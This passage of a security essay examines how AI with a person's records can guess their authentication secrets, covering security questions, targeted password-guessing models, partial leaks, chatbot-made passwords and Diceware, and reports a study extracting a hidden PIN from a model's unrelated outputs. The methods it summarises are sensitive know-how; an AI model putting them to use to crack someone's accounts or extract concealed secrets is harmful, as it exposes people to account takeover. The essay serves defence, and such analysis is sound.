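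*Is Knowledge-Based Authentication Enough for Remote Signing?*, by the electronic-signature company Verdocs, notes that the handbook cites a NIST guideline by a title that NIST retired in 2017. Verdocs also argues that the two agencies do not strictly contradict each other, because NIST's ban applies to identity proofing and does not stop the IRS from requiring the questions in its own programme. That reading of the rules may be right, but it doesn't make the answers any harder to find.

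The handbook gives another biographical fact that works as a secret, the taxpayer's adjusted gross income from the previous year. Taxpayers who sign their return with a PIN they chose can use it to prove their identity. The IRS tells preparers to recommend that clients keep a copy of the completed return to help with authentication the following year. This is sensible advice, but the copy often ends up as a PDF in an email account, where an intruder can find the number in seconds.

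The agency relies on facts over the phone too. The IRS's *Centralized Authentication Policy* (2025) tells staff to check callers' details, including their date of birth and the address on file. If a caller gets only those two wrong, staff ask more questions. This helps people who have moved, but it also gives an impostor with incomplete data another chance.

The main argument for these checks is that they are rarely used alone. Google never let people recover an account with a right answer by itself, and Bonneau, Caron and colleagues concluded that security questions still had some use when combined with other signals. Such a question can stop a careless thief who has a stolen phone and knows nothing about its owner. But the argument no longer applies when an impostor has copied the owner's voice and faked their phone number, and the question is the only check left.

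### Questions that a model writes from a user's documents

Language models could also improve the questions. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, 2026) proposes that the verifier keep a document about each user, which might contain personal information, purchases or recent account activity. When the user logs in, a language model uses the document to write new questions and reference answers, and the user replies in ordinary language.

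The system then checks each reply in two ways. The model judges whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. Separate software converts both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the lists are. Raising the similarity threshold makes this second check stricter, and lowering it makes the check more lenient. Chan and Chan also noticed that models took too many questions from the beginning and end of a document, which would make the questions easier to anticipate, so their system divides the document into segments and takes the same number of questions from each.

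The proposal fixes some weaknesses. The user can say "Central High" or "Central High School" and get in either way. The questions can also change at every login, so an eavesdropper who records one answer may not be able to reuse it.

In tests with the model Llama 3.3, the system accepted 99.5% of correct answers with altered wording and 0.1% of wrong answers. Chan and Chan prepared 1,000 questions with model answers, such as the pet's name "Coco" or the last underground station that the user had left. They made correct variants by adding or removing words that did not affect the meaning, and they supplied the wrong answers as well. No impostor took part, so the experiment measured only whether the system can tell a right answer from a wrong one. An impostor's chance of being accepted also depends on how often they would have the right answer, so it could be higher than 0.1%.

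The two rates can still be combined with an assumption about the attacker. Let $a$ be the probability that the adversary has the right answer to a question. The system then accepts its reply with probability

$$0.995\,a + 0.001\,(1-a).$$

If the adversary is always wrong, $a$ is 0 and the system accepts the reported 0.1% of its replies. If it is right half the time, the system accepts about 50%. If it holds the same document as the verifier, it can search the document for each answer, and $a$ might be 0.95 or higher. The system would then accept at least 94.5% of its replies, and this rate would get closer to $a$ as the system got better at recognising correct answers.

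The real user might do worse than that. No users took part in the test either, so the 99.5% assumes that the person knows the answer. Another sample question is which cinema the user last visited. Many people could not say, but a ticket receipt or location log would show it. Questions about small recent events favour whoever has the better records, which is probably the AI.

Chan and Chan consider an attacker who has gathered some of the information from outside sources, so they spread their questions across the document. That helps if the attacker has only the first page. The scheme would also be stronger if the verifier drew on data that nobody else had, such as its own internal logs. But most transactions leave the customer with a copy, in a receipt, a notification or a bank statement. The verifier would need events that it recorded, that left no trace anywhere else, and that the customer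 still remembers. There may be a few, but a system that writes questions automatically from purchase histories doesn't select for them.

### Asking more questions

Chan and Chan compensate for lenient matching by asking more questions. Many verifiers do the same, reasonably assuming that an impostor who knows one fact may not know five.

Google never asked users more than one question, but Bursztein and Caron estimated the effect of asking its two easiest questions together. With ten guesses, an attacker had a 6.9% chance of getting the user's city of birth and a 14.6% chance of getting the father's middle name, but only a 1% chance of getting both. However, honest users would recall both answers only 59% of the time, compared with 79% for the city alone.

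The 1% figure comes from multiplying the two separate chances of success (0.069 × 0.146 ≈ 0.01), which is valid only if success on one question doesn't change the chance of success on the other. That is roughly true for a stranger trying popular answers, but not for an adversary with a birth certificate that gives both the city and the father's full name.

Suppose a thief has a file with all the answers for half of the people on a list, and for the other half has to guess, with a 10% chance on each question. If the verifier asks $n$ questions and requires every answer to be right, the thief passes with probability

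$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1^{\,n}.$$

The thief's chance of passing is 55% with one question, 50.5% with two, and barely above 50% with five, because extra questions only make guessing less likely to succeed. If the account's owner recalls each answer independently 75% of the time, their chance of passing all five is about 24%, roughly half the thief's. A verifier could forgive a mistake or two to help the owner, but that would also help the thief.

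If the five answers are instead in five unrelated files, and the thief has a separate 50% chance of holding each one, the chance of passing is 55% for each question and about 5% for all five. More questions help in this case because the thief needs more files. A verifier facing criminals who have only a leaked credit database could therefore gain something by also asking about a school or a former job.

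Records held by different organisations often end up together in a person's email. A credit agency, a school and a vet don't share their databases, but they all write to the same customer. An intruder who gets into that customer's email may find the loan agreement, the school report and the vet's bill in one search.

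## Secrets people choose for themselves

A chosen secret is one its owner invented, such as a typical password, rather than a fact about their family or schools. No registry office or credit agency has it on file, but it can still get into the digital record, since people email passwords to each other. Many people assume that if the owner has told nobody and written nothing down, nobody could work out the secret from facts about the owner.

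The secrets people invent are related to other facts about them. A guesser who knows someone's name, birthday or other passwords does much better than one who knows nothing about that person.

### How a model guesses a password

A guessing model works through a password one character at a time. Write $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ for the characters of a password $x$, and $z$ for what the adversary knows about its owner. The model estimates how likely each character is, given the characters before it and $z$, then multiplies the estimates:

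$$P(x \mid z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}, z).$$

Researchers train password-guessing models on leaked passwords. Training adjusts the model to make the correct next character in each password more likely. To produce guesses, the software extends the most likely partial passwords, drops the rest, and sorts the finished ones by probability.

Suppose Anna, who was born in 1989 and whose first dog was Biscuit, picks the password Biscuit89. A model with no data about her might give "Biscuit" a 1 in 100,000 chance and "89" a 1 in 100 chance of coming after it, or 1 in 10 million for the whole password. If the model has the dog's name and Anna's birth year, and was trained on data showing that people often join the two, the chances might rise to 1 in 50 and 1 in 5, or 1 in 250 overall. If it then tries the most likely passwords first, it will reach Biscuit89 within 250 guesses,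 because at most 250 passwords can each have a probability that high.

Biscuit89 has nine characters, but length is a good measure of how hard a password is to guess only if the characters were picked at random. Adding an exclamation mark would satisfy many websites, but a model trained on millions of passwords has learned that habit too. *A Survey on Password Guessing* (2022) gives the example "1qa2ws3ed4rf", which looks random but runs down the columns of a keyboard. The survey also notes that a site's password rules help an attacker, who can skip every guess the site would have rejected.

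Some newer password guessers start from a language model already trained on ordinary text. In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on passwords from a 2009 leak. In 100 million guesses, it produced 22.5% of the leaked passwords they had kept out of training, compared with 19.4% for an earlier model trained only on passwords. The new model was also larger and had more training, so knowledge of language may not explain the whole gain.

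### Guessing from personal details

The strongest published results for guessing passwords from personal details come from PassLLM, a method of training language models for the task. Zou, An and Wang, in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (2025), tested it on real leaked passwords, using 11 datasets across all their experiments. Given personal details about each user and 100 guesses, PassLLM found the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of ordinary users, depending on the dataset.

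A hundred guesses is also NIST's limit on consecutive failed logins for government systems, so an attacker wouldn't have to steal a password database to achieve these rates. Many commercial sites have looser limits. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) cites a measurement that found ten of the most popular websites allowed between 120 and 1,440 login attempts a day.

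The success rates also limit how unpredictable the passwords can be. Since $k$ guesses succeed with probability at most $k \cdot 2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the average min-entropy, a rate of 31.63% in 100 guesses means that $H$ is at most about 8.3 bits. The lowest rate, 12.54%, gives at most 9.6 bits, compared with about 52 bits for eight random keyboard characters.

Such a low average means that a sizeable minority of passwords are very easy to guess from their owners' details, not that every password is weak. *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character* (Zou, Wang and Duan, 2026) cites earlier research that found between 37% and 51% of users build passwords from their personal information.

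### Guessing from another password

A person's old passwords are even more revealing than their birthday. The average user has 80 to 107 online accounts, according to studies that Li and Wang cite, and few people invent a new password for each. Between 20% and 59% of users reuse a password exactly, and 21% to 33% slightly change an existing one.

Li and Wang built a model called KNNGuess that takes one of a person's passwords and guesses another. They matched email addresses across leaks to find pairs of passwords belonging to the same person, drawing on 12 datasets with 4.8 billion passwords in all. The model makes three predictions for each new character and blends them:

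- The first, with half the weight, comes from a network that has read the old password and the new one so far.
- The second, with 40%, comes from looking up the 32 most similar situations among the training pairs and checking which character came next.
- The third, with 10%, considers only the part of the password that the model is currently writing, such as a run of digits.

The model then merges its guesses with a list of popular passwords.

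The table shows how often KNNGuess succeeded. The careful users are mostly customers of a web-hosting company. Many of them are website administrators, whom Li and Wang expect to know more about security.

| Guesses | Ordinary users who changed their password | Careful users who changed their password | All ordinary users | All careful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.72% | 5.91% | 42.98% | 22.95% |
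| 100 | 25.40% | 10.26% | 47.10% | 26.61% |
| 1,000 | 30.62% | 15.89% | 50.72% | 31.24% |

The last two columns include people who used the same password on both sites. The model always tries the old password first, and in tests on ordinary users, that guess alone worked for 19% to 33% of them. Further guesses add much less. Going from ten guesses to 1,000 raises the success rate for these users by less than eight percentage points, so a strict limit on attempts wouldn't protect most of the people whose passwords KNNGuess found.

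Careful users did much better, but the attack still guessed the new passwords of one in ten of those who had changed theirs within 100 tries. To defeat it, a user has to choose a new password that is very different from the old one. Li and Wang designed the lookup step partly to catch larger changes, such as from "Shark0301" to "Bear11", which keeps the animal theme and some of the digits. Only 636 of the roughly 35,000 passwords the model cracked were of this kind. Most were small edits, and more than 6,000 were popular passwords.

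An adversary with the full record may hold a dozen of the person's old passwords from different breaches, and can see how that person tends to change them. If the password was "Autumn2023!" at one site and "Winter2024!" at another, a fairly simple model could guess the next one.

### When part of a password leaks

Partial information about a password can also leak. Phone browsers briefly show each character as the user types it, so someone nearby can see part of the password. The size of encrypted web traffic can reveal a password's length. Zou, Wang and Duan cite a study in which at least 84% of the hundred most popular websites were vulnerable to this.

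Zou, Wang and Duan measured how much these fragments help an attacker who gets ten guesses and already knows some personal details. Knowing the length raised the success rate by 47% to 82%. Attackers who knew both the length and one character succeeded 7% to 29% of the time, roughly twice as often as those who knew neither. If they also had one of the person's other passwords, the rate was 33% to 73%. The first character helped somewhat more than a random one, presumably because it often shows which name or word the password begins with.

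Leaking one character from a set of 94 can lower a secret's average min-entropy by at most 6.6 bits. A password of 12 random characters would still have about 72 bits after one leaked. A password someone chose may have fewer than ten bits to begin with, so a small leak can remove much of its protection.

Short codes are vulnerable even when they are random. An attacker might learn the digits of a PIN, but not their order, from smudges on a keypad. In tests on user-chosen 4-digit PINs, knowing the digits raised the success rate within ten guesses from 14% to 35%. A random PIN would have been no safer, because four different digits have only 24 possible orders.

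*Tail exponents of conditional guesswork via the method of types* (2026) calculates how long a password must be to stay hard to guess as more of it leaks. In its example, each character is drawn independently from an uneven distribution over 100 symbols, and the attacker learns about half the characters. The password then needs about 24 characters to limit the attacker's chance of guessing it in a few tries to one in a million. A 24-character sentence offers no such guarantee, because people don't choose characters independently, and someone who sees every other letter of a sentence can often read it.

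### An experiment in which language models failed

One experiment seems to contradict all this. Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Fails*, gave three language models the details of 20,000 people, including their names, birth dates, hobbies and favourite words. With ten guesses per person, no model got more than 1.34% of the passwords right, even when differences in capital letters and symbols were ignored. When the guess had to match exactly, no model got any right.

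Rehman and colleagues used a program to generate profiles of fake people for the experiment, and they do not explain how they made the passwords. This matters because if a program made them at random, no method could guess them well, but if it joined names to years, a simple rule that does the same would find many of them. Conventional methods succeeded far more often than the models, although the paper gives the rule-based method's score as 21.9% in a table and 33.07% in the text. Those scores suggest that many of the passwords followed simple rules, but they can't show whether real people follow the same ones.

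The models were also small and old, with about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer, while leading models have vastly more. Each could reply with only 50 to 80 tokens (word fragments), which may be too few for ten passwords. One model scored exactly 0.57% with one, five or ten guesses, which would happen if it rarely produced more than one usable answer.

Size is probably not the main reason they failed. Mazin, Zorin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing*, used a version of PassLLM built on a model with only half a billion parameters, smaller than two of the three that Rehman and colleagues tested. Unlike those models, it had been trained on leaked passwords. With 20,000 guesses and no personal details, it found 2.02% of a set of real passwords. An automated search for better instructions then raised this to 8.48% without changing the model.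 The search picked the instructions that scored best on those same passwords, which inflates the top result, but the average across that run was still 6.89%.

The experiment by Rehman and colleagues is good evidence that small, general-purpose models guess passwords badly without special training. It is weak evidence about current models, and almost no evidence about whether real people's passwords depend on their lives. Mazin and colleagues' result is a reason to distrust any single low score, because changing only the wording could quadruple it.

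### From a few details to a full record

The successful attacks have limits too. Li and Wang's leaks date from 2011 to 2021, and people may choose passwords differently now, especially if a password manager chooses for them. But habits seem to change slowly. Anand and colleagues' model, trained on the 2009 leak, kept 79% of its success rate on passwords from a 2020 leak, even after they removed every password that also appeared in the older leak. Many leaked passwords also protected accounts their owners cared little about, and people often choose more complex passwords for accounts that matter.

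The attackers in these experiments knew very little about their victims. The personal details in Zou, Wang and Duan's datasets were an email address, a user name, a real name, a birthday and sometimes a phone number. A full record would add children, pets, football teams, favourite songs, former addresses and years of conversation.

Researchers have long expected such material to help attackers guess passwords. *When Privacy meets Security* (2013) proposed using information from social networks to crack passwords, and *Smarter Password Guessing Techniques Leveraging Contextual Information and OSINT* (2020) proposed building a personal dictionary for each target from public sources. Carlini and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a language model could gather facts about a person by itself and then guess that person's most likely passwords. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network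 Data Exposure* (2025) may come closest to testing this. It describes a tool that rates a password's strength against what social networks reveal about its owner.

No published experiment seems to have given a guesser everything a person has written and counted how many of that person's passwords it found. This may be because volunteers would have to hand over both their passwords and their private archives.

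In theory, an ideal adversary's average success rate never falls when it learns more, because it can ignore whatever is irrelevant. Irrelevant details in ten years of email might mislead a real model, but it could also start with the five basic fields and use the rest only to add candidates. The measured rates are therefore better read as a lower bound on what an AI with the full record could do than as an estimate of it.

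PassLLM failed to guess between 68% and 87% of ordinary users' passwords. Those passwords would withstand a stranger who knows the owner's name and birthday and has to guess through a login page. But the result doesn't show that they are unrelated to their owners' lives. Some probably came from a random generator, so personal data wouldn't help anyone guess them. Others may contain a street name or a nickname that wasn't in the data, and the model might have guessed some if it had been allowed more than 100 attempts.

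Offline guessing recovers many of these secrets. An older neural network matched 70% of passwords in $10^{15}$ guesses, according to *Multilingual AI-Driven Password Strength Estimation with Similarity-Based Detection* (2026). That many guesses would take about 28 hours at ten billion a second against a fast hash. A single machine making 10,000 guesses a second against a slow hash would need more than 3,000 years.

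### Phrases, quotations and private jokes

People who distrust passwords often use a phrase instead. A phrase is longer, but its earlier words make the later ones easier to predict. If someone invents a five-word sentence and a language model gives each word, on average, a 1 in 50 chance given the words before it, the whole sentence has about a 1 in 300 million chance. If the model also has access to the person's messages, which show their favourite subjects and expressions, the chance per word might be 1 in 10, or 1 in 100,000 for the sentence. Five words drawn with dice from a standard list of 7,776 would have a chance of about 1 in 28 billion billion, regardless of what data the model had.

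These figures are invented, but even at 1 in 100,000, the sentence would almost certainly stop a caller who gets three attempts, though not an attacker who can test guesses offline.

Typing a phrase can also expose it. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026) describes software that works out what someone typed from the sound of the keys. It recovered 42.6% of sentences exactly on its own, and 66.5% when a language model corrected the likely mistakes. The correction helped with passwords people had made up, but much less with random strings, because the other characters in a random string give no clue to which one is wrong. If someone logs in during a video call, a recording of the call could be enough to recover what they typed.

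Quotations are weaker than original sentences because the adversary can list them in advance. If there were 100 million lines that somebody might quote, picking one at random would give fewer than 27 bits of entropy. But people choose lines they love, and a record may contain their e-book highlights, playlists and the films they have watched. If that narrows the list to 2,000 equally likely lines, about 11 bits remain.

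Older guessing software often misses references like these. *KAPG* (2025) explains that models trained only on leaked passwords struggle with references to popular culture and current events, such as "covid19", because the leaks rarely contain them. It addresses this by giving the guesser outside knowledge. A general language model already has plenty of that knowledge, so a reference to an obscure film makes a weak secret.

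A private joke can be easy to find even though no book contains it, because friends repeat their jokes, often in messages. An AI could compare two people's messages with ordinary English and list the expressions that are unusually common between them. If a couple call their unreliable car "the Admiral" in 40 messages, the name would probably be near the top of that list, making it a poor code word.

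Changing the joke may not solve the problem, because an adversary can try variations on "the Admiral", such as "Admiral Rust" or "the Captain", as KNNGuess does with passwords. A joke the friends have only told aloud is much harder to find, provided no device recorded it.

### Passwords from a chatbot

Someone who doubts they can invent a good password may ask a chatbot for one. The result looks random, often with 16 or more mixed characters, but a language model generates likely text, so some passwords are far likelier than others.

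The security company Irregular tested how predictable AI-generated passwords are, using models from early 2026. For *Vibe Password Generation*, it gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations, and the model produced the same 16-character password 18 times. An attacker who knew where the password came from would therefore guess it on the first try about 36% of the time, which corresponds to a min-entropy of about 1.5 bits. Popular strength calculators, including the one in the password manager KeePass, rate a password of this kind at around 100 bits.

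Irregular estimated the Shannon entropy at about 27 bits for the Claude passwords and about 20 for one from GPT-5.2. This measure overstates how hard the most common password is to guess. Raising the temperature, which controls how varied the model's output is, to its maximum didn't help much, and two of ten passwords were still the most common one. Newer models may behave differently, and the exact wording of the request also affects the results.

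In another test, language models wrote 25,000 passwords tailored to 100 volunteers, and PassBERT, a guessing model from 2023, found only 22 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Social data puts user passwords at risk in unexpected ways*. This doesn't establish that such passwords are hard to guess, because PassBERT learned from passwords that people choose. An adversary who suspected that a chatbot wrote the password would ask the same chatbot for thousands of passwords and try the most frequent first. With the full record, the adversary may not need to guess at all, because the password could be in the saved conversation.

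Some people have passwords made up by an AI without having asked for one. Irregular found that coding agents, which write and run software for their users, sometimes invented passwords for the databases they set up, even though they can run a proper random generator with a single command. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a generator when asked to "generate" a password, but often made up the password itself when asked to "suggest" one.

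Language models can still help make good secrets if the words are chosen at random. In *LLM-Generated Passphrases That Are Secure and Easy to Remember*, Li, Geiping and colleagues (2025) have a model write phrases and use its probabilities to calculate how unpredictable they are. They then adjust how the software picks words until the phrases have enough entropy.

Even personal details can be used safely in a password. *Making the Memorable Unguessable*, by Adjei and Vargas Martin, describes a method that cuts a person's details into four-character pieces, draws three at random, and inserts a random digit and symbol. In a study that 60 people completed, these passwords were easier to remember than fully random ones. If someone's details yield 100 different pieces, an adversary who has them all still faces a million combinations, or about 20 bits, from the three draws alone. The user then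 picks a favourite from 20 such passwords, which can reduce the password's strength by up to 4.3 bits.

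## Secrets drawn at random

A random secret comes from dice or a random generator, so its value doesn't depend on the habits of the person who uses it. An AI might know Anna well enough to predict the password she would invent, but nothing it has read about her makes one roll of the dice more likely than another.

### Why more data does not help

The argument for random secrets has three premises:

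- The draw was fair, so each of $N$ possible secrets had the same chance, $1/N$.
- Nothing about the person affected the draw.
- Nothing that entered the record afterwards depended on the result.

With $X$ for the secret and $z$ for the record, as before, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(X=x \mid Z=z) = P(X=x) \cdot \frac{P(Z=z \mid X=x)}{P(Z=z)}.$$

The fraction is the probability of this record if the secret were $x$, divided by the record's overall probability. If the record neither influenced the draw nor reflects its result, it is equally likely whatever the dice showed, so the fraction is 1 for every $x$. The adversary's probability for each candidate is then still $1/N$, and $k$ guesses succeed with probability $k/N$.

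Greater intelligence doesn't change this. If the record is independent of the secret, so is everything an AI can compute from it, even if it also uses random numbers of its own.

The draw has to come from dice or a proper generator. Choices that people make in their heads may look random but aren't, and *FLIPS* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that people can be identified by how their made-up random numbers depart from randomness. Chatbots' choices also depart from randomness. None of the 50 passwords that Irregular got from Claude Opus 4.6 repeated a character, whereas about 84% of truly random 16-character passwords drawn from a set of 70 characters would.

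### Copies and traces

The premise about what happens after the draw is the one that usually fails. The record can contain an obvious copy of the phrase, such as a photograph, but it can also contain a trace, which is anything that would have been different if the dice had landed differently.

Suppose Anna rolls a word she doesn't know. In *Decreasing randomness from Diceware*, a discussion on the forum of the password manager 1Password, one contributor encourages people to spend a couple of minutes getting to know an obscure word. That probably helps them remember it, but if Anna uses a search engine, her search history will include the word. An adversary that learns one of her six words this way learns nothing about the other five, because each roll is independent.

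AI assistants can also leave traces of a secret in unrelated outputs. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and told it not to reveal the PIN. They then asked the model for lists of ten random even numbers and threw away every list that contained the PIN or something close to it.

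The PIN still affected the lists slightly, because a language model's output probabilities depend on all the text it has been given. An attacker with a copy of the model can insert each candidate PIN in turn, calculate how likely the model would then be to produce the lists, and choose the PIN that makes them most likely. With about 20 lists per PIN, this method found 24 of 50 PINs exactly, and the right PIN was among the top five candidates for 36 of the 50. Each list moved the fraction in Bayes' rule only slightly away from 1, but the effects accumulated across the lists.

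Stricter instructions reduced the leakage but did not stop it. In an easier test, the attacker saw one list and had to say which of four PINs the model held, or whether it held none. The attacker was right 79% of the time with the usual instructions and 44% of the time when the instructions warned of an audit for leaks. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The attack needs the model's internal numbers and a close approximation of its instructions. It also worked much less well on two other small models, recovering one of six PINs on one and none on the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not try longer secrets or ordinary prose, so the result is little evidence about whether a six-word phrase mentioned once to a commercial chatbot could be recovered. But it does show that a secret can be recovered even if the assistant never repeats it. People can easily avoid this risk by not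 telling the assistant the secret.

### Dice, words and computing power

The usual way to draw a memorable secret is to roll dice to pick words from a list. Arnold Reinhold published the first popular list, Diceware, in 1995. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, released an easier one in 2016, without oddities such as "zf" and "vacuo". Both have 7,776 words, because five dice rolls have $6^5 = 7{,}776$ possible sequences.

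EFF's *Diceware* (2025), a one-page guide, describes the procedure. The user rolls five dice, reads them from left to right, and looks up the number. A roll of 4, 3, 4, 6, 3 gives "panoramic". Five more rolls complete a six-word phrase, and the user then makes up a little story that contains the words in order.

EFF also made sure that no word on its list is the beginning of another. The original list has "in", "put" and "input", so if someone leaves out the spaces, different rolls can produce the same phrase.

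Each word adds $\log_2 7776 \approx 12.9$ bits of entropy, so six words give about 77.5. All the phrases are equally likely, so Shannon entropy and min-entropy are the same, and no order of guessing is better than another. If the hash has no flaw, an offline attacker therefore needs computing power rather than insight.

The search takes longer when the hash is slower to compute. An ordinary processor can compute a fast hash about ten million times a second, according to *Towards reliable storage of 56-bit secrets in human memory* (Bonneau and Schechter, 2014). If the system repeats the hash until one check takes 2 milliseconds, each guess takes about $2^{14}$ times as much computation, which is like adding 14 bits to the secret. A check that takes 2 seconds adds about 24 bits. The table shows how long an attacker would need to try every phrase, assuming that the attacker can compute $10^{12}$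 fast hashes a second and that the slower hashes delay the attacker by the same factors.

| Words | Bits | Fast hash | 2-millisecond hash | 2-second hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.8 | half a second | 2 hours | 3 months |
| 4 | 51.7 | 1 hour | 1.9 years | 1,900 years |
| 5 | 64.6 | 11 months | 15,000 years | 15 million years |
| 6 | 77.5 | 7,000 years | 115 million years | 118 billion years |

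On average, the attacker succeeds halfway through. A rich attacker could also buy far more than $10^{12}$ guesses a second. Bonneau and Schechter estimated from the earnings of Bitcoin miners, who compute hashes for money, that $2^{80}$ fast hashes would have cost about a billion dollars in 2013. At that price, trying every six-word phrase would have cost roughly $180 million against a fast hash and $3 trillion against the 2-millisecond hash. Computing has become cheaper since, but a seventh word would multiply the cost by 7,776.

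Users rarely know which hash a website uses, so six words is a good choice when offline guessing is possible. NIST recommends that systems add a hashing or encryption step with a secret key stored separately from the hashes. A thief who steals the hashes without the key then can't test guesses.

Online, much shorter phrases are enough. A hundred guesses at two random words have about a 1 in 600,000 chance of success, and three guesses at a single word have about a 1 in 2,600 chance.

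### Redrawing until the phrase is pleasant

Dice often produce an ugly phrase, and people are tempted to roll again. This brings their taste back into the secret, though the harm has a limit. Suppose someone draws $m$ phrases and keeps their favourite. A given phrase can be the favourite only if it was among the $m$ draws, which happens with probability at most $m/N$. So even an adversary that knows the person's taste perfectly has at most an $m/N$ chance with its best guess, and

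$$H_\infty \ge \log_2 N - \log_2 m.$$

Picking the best of eight phrases therefore weakens the secret by at most 3 bits. Reinhold (2000), in *Re: Automatic passphrase generation*, gave the same figure and thought attackers would find it hard to exploit the whole loss. Rick Smith, whom he was answering, doubted that the loss mattered because he knew of no algorithm for judging how memorable a phrase is. A language model could probably make a decent attempt at that now, so it is safer to subtract all 3 bits.

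People redraw a lot. In *User Perceptions of Five-Word Passwords*, Wu, Munyendo and colleagues (2022) offered participants five random words from a list of 1,630, which gives about 53 bits. In a group of 50 who could replace the whole phrase by pressing a button, only seven kept the first one. The group saw about 11 phrases each on average, and one person saw 87. When people stop as soon as they are satisfied, the bound still holds on average with $m$ as the mean number of draws, so this group lost at most about 3.4 bits.

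Replacing words one at a time weakens a phrase much more than replacing the whole phrase. Choosing among five whole phrases removes at most 2.3 bits of randomness, but choosing among five options for each of five words gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible phrases and can remove 11.6 bits. Another group in the same study had a button to replace each word and went through about five options per word. One participant kept going until all the words started with the same letter. Another tried 144 words in the last position before choosing "girl".

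Rejecting disliked words by a fixed rule weakens a passphrase very little. According to the 1Password discussion, someone who refuses 5% of the Diceware list is in effect using a list of 7,387 words. That reduces the entropy of a six-word phrase by less than half a bit, even if the adversary knows which words the person refuses.

A middle option is for people to build a phrase from a random array of words. *Improving security and usability of passphrases with guided word choice* (Blanchard, Malaingre and Selker, 2018) reports that such phrases kept 97% to 99% of the maximum entropy, and that participants made fewer than half as many memory mistakes as people with assigned phrases. Word familiarity affected the participants' choices, and the entropy figure appears to describe those choices across the whole group. An adversary with one person's messages might predict that person's choices better,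 so the real loss of entropy could be larger.

### Remembering a random secret

Security engineers long assumed that people can't memorise strong random secrets. Bonneau and Schechter tested this assumption by hiding the memory training inside another task. They hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to play a one-minute attention game 90 times within 15 days. For each session, participants had to log in with a password they had chosen, followed by a short security code.

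At first the code appeared above the box, and participants only had to copy it. The delay before it appeared then grew by a third of a second with each login, up to ten seconds, so anyone who typed the code from memory saved time. After a participant did this three times in a row, the system added another piece. The full secret had three pieces totaling 56 bits, either 12 random letters or six words from a list of 676.

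Of the participants who finished, 94% learned the whole secret, after a median of 36 logins. The codes added less than 12 minutes in total. Four people later admitted pretending not to know the second piece so that they wouldn't get a third. At least three days after the last login, 98 of 112 people recalled the secret exactly. About two weeks after that, 61 of 104 did. People recalled words slightly better than letters, but the difference could have been due to chance.

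Only 21% said they had stored the code outside their memory, and these stored copies don't seem to explain the high recall rates. In the first follow-up, 82% of those who had stored the code recalled it, compared with 89% of those who hadn't.

Das, Hong and Schechter (2016), in *Testing Computer-Aided Mnemonics and Feedback for Fast Memorization of High-Value Secrets*, repeated the experiment with 45 logins and some new teaching methods. In the best method, participants wrote a story of two vivid sentences, each linking three of their words in order, and needed a median of 7.5 practice sessions instead of 12. Their perfect recall after two weeks was also higher, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers allowed one swap of neighbouring words. With the swap allowed, recall was 84% for the story group and 65% for plain repetition. Allowing it makes the secret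 2.6 bits weaker. Two other methods, rhyming cues and a progress display, did worse than plain repetition.

Participants in Wu and colleagues' study had far less practice. They created a phrase, typed it a few times in one sitting, and came back two weeks later.

| Study | Secret | Practice | Exact recall about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonneau and Schechter | 56 bits | up to 90 logins | 59% |
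| Das and colleagues, repetition | 56 bits | 45 logins | 60% |
| Das and colleagues, story | 56 bits | 45 logins | 75% |
| Wu and colleagues, no notes or software | five words | one sitting | 2 of 34 people |

The last row includes 11 people who had picked their own five words, and only one of them remembered the words. Practice seems to matter more than who picks the words, although the participants had little reason to care about a phrase invented for a survey. Even well-trained people forgot a lot within two weeks of stopping practice, so a secret for rare emergencies needs occasional rehearsal. Bonneau and Schechter suggest letting people log in with a weaker method until they have learned the strong secret.

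### A secret that its owner cannot state

A person can know something without being able to say it, as cyclists know how to balance. Bojinov and colleagues (2012), in *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, used this kind of knowledge to protect secrets from an attacker who threatens the owner. Participants played a game in which circles fell down six columns, and they pressed the matching key for each circle at the right moment. Most of the circles followed a hidden sequence of 30 keys, in which every ordered pair of different keys occurred exactly once. There are $6^4 \times 24^6$ such sequences, about 248 billion, so a random one has about 38 bits of entropy.

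After 30 to 45 minutes of training, participants hit 79.2% of the circles in their own sequence and 70.6% in unfamiliar sequences. They rated their own sequence as only slightly more familiar than others, and the researchers concluded that participants could not have reproduced it. To log in, a user plays for five or six minutes while the system checks whether they do better on the secret sequence than on two decoys.

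The method is too unreliable for ordinary use. The difference was statistically detectable in 25 of 35 people right after training and in 15 of 32 after a week. With a test twice as long, it was detectable in 49 of 80 after two weeks.

The 38-bit figure also overstates the security, because an impostor doesn't have to guess the sequence. A good player could do badly on purpose on two of the three sequences and pass a third of the time. Bojinov and colleagues propose training people on four sequences and hiding them among eight decoys, which would reduce the impostor's chance to 1 in 495.

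The system is meant for a guarded entrance, where someone can check that a person is playing without electronic help. The server has to store the sequence, and an eavesdropper who records several logins can reconstruct it. Still, the owner can't text this secret to a spouse or save it in a file, which is an unusual advantage.

### Writing the secret down

Most people want to store a random phrase somewhere. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 82 of the 116 people who returned had used an aid such as a paper note, a digital file or a password manager.

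Photographing the phrase or saving it in an unencrypted note puts it in the digital record. An adversary with the full record can then guess it with a probability of nearly 1, up from 1 in $2^{77}$, because language models can easily search text and read photographed documents.

Storing only the reminder is also risky. Das and colleagues showed participants who had forgotten their secrets their own story sentences with the secret words blanked out, and 12 of 13 recovered the secret, allowing for small errors. They warned that an attacker might also guess the words from the sentences. Language models are good at filling in blanks. If a model could narrow each blank to five equally likely words, the 56-bit secret would have only about 14 bits left.

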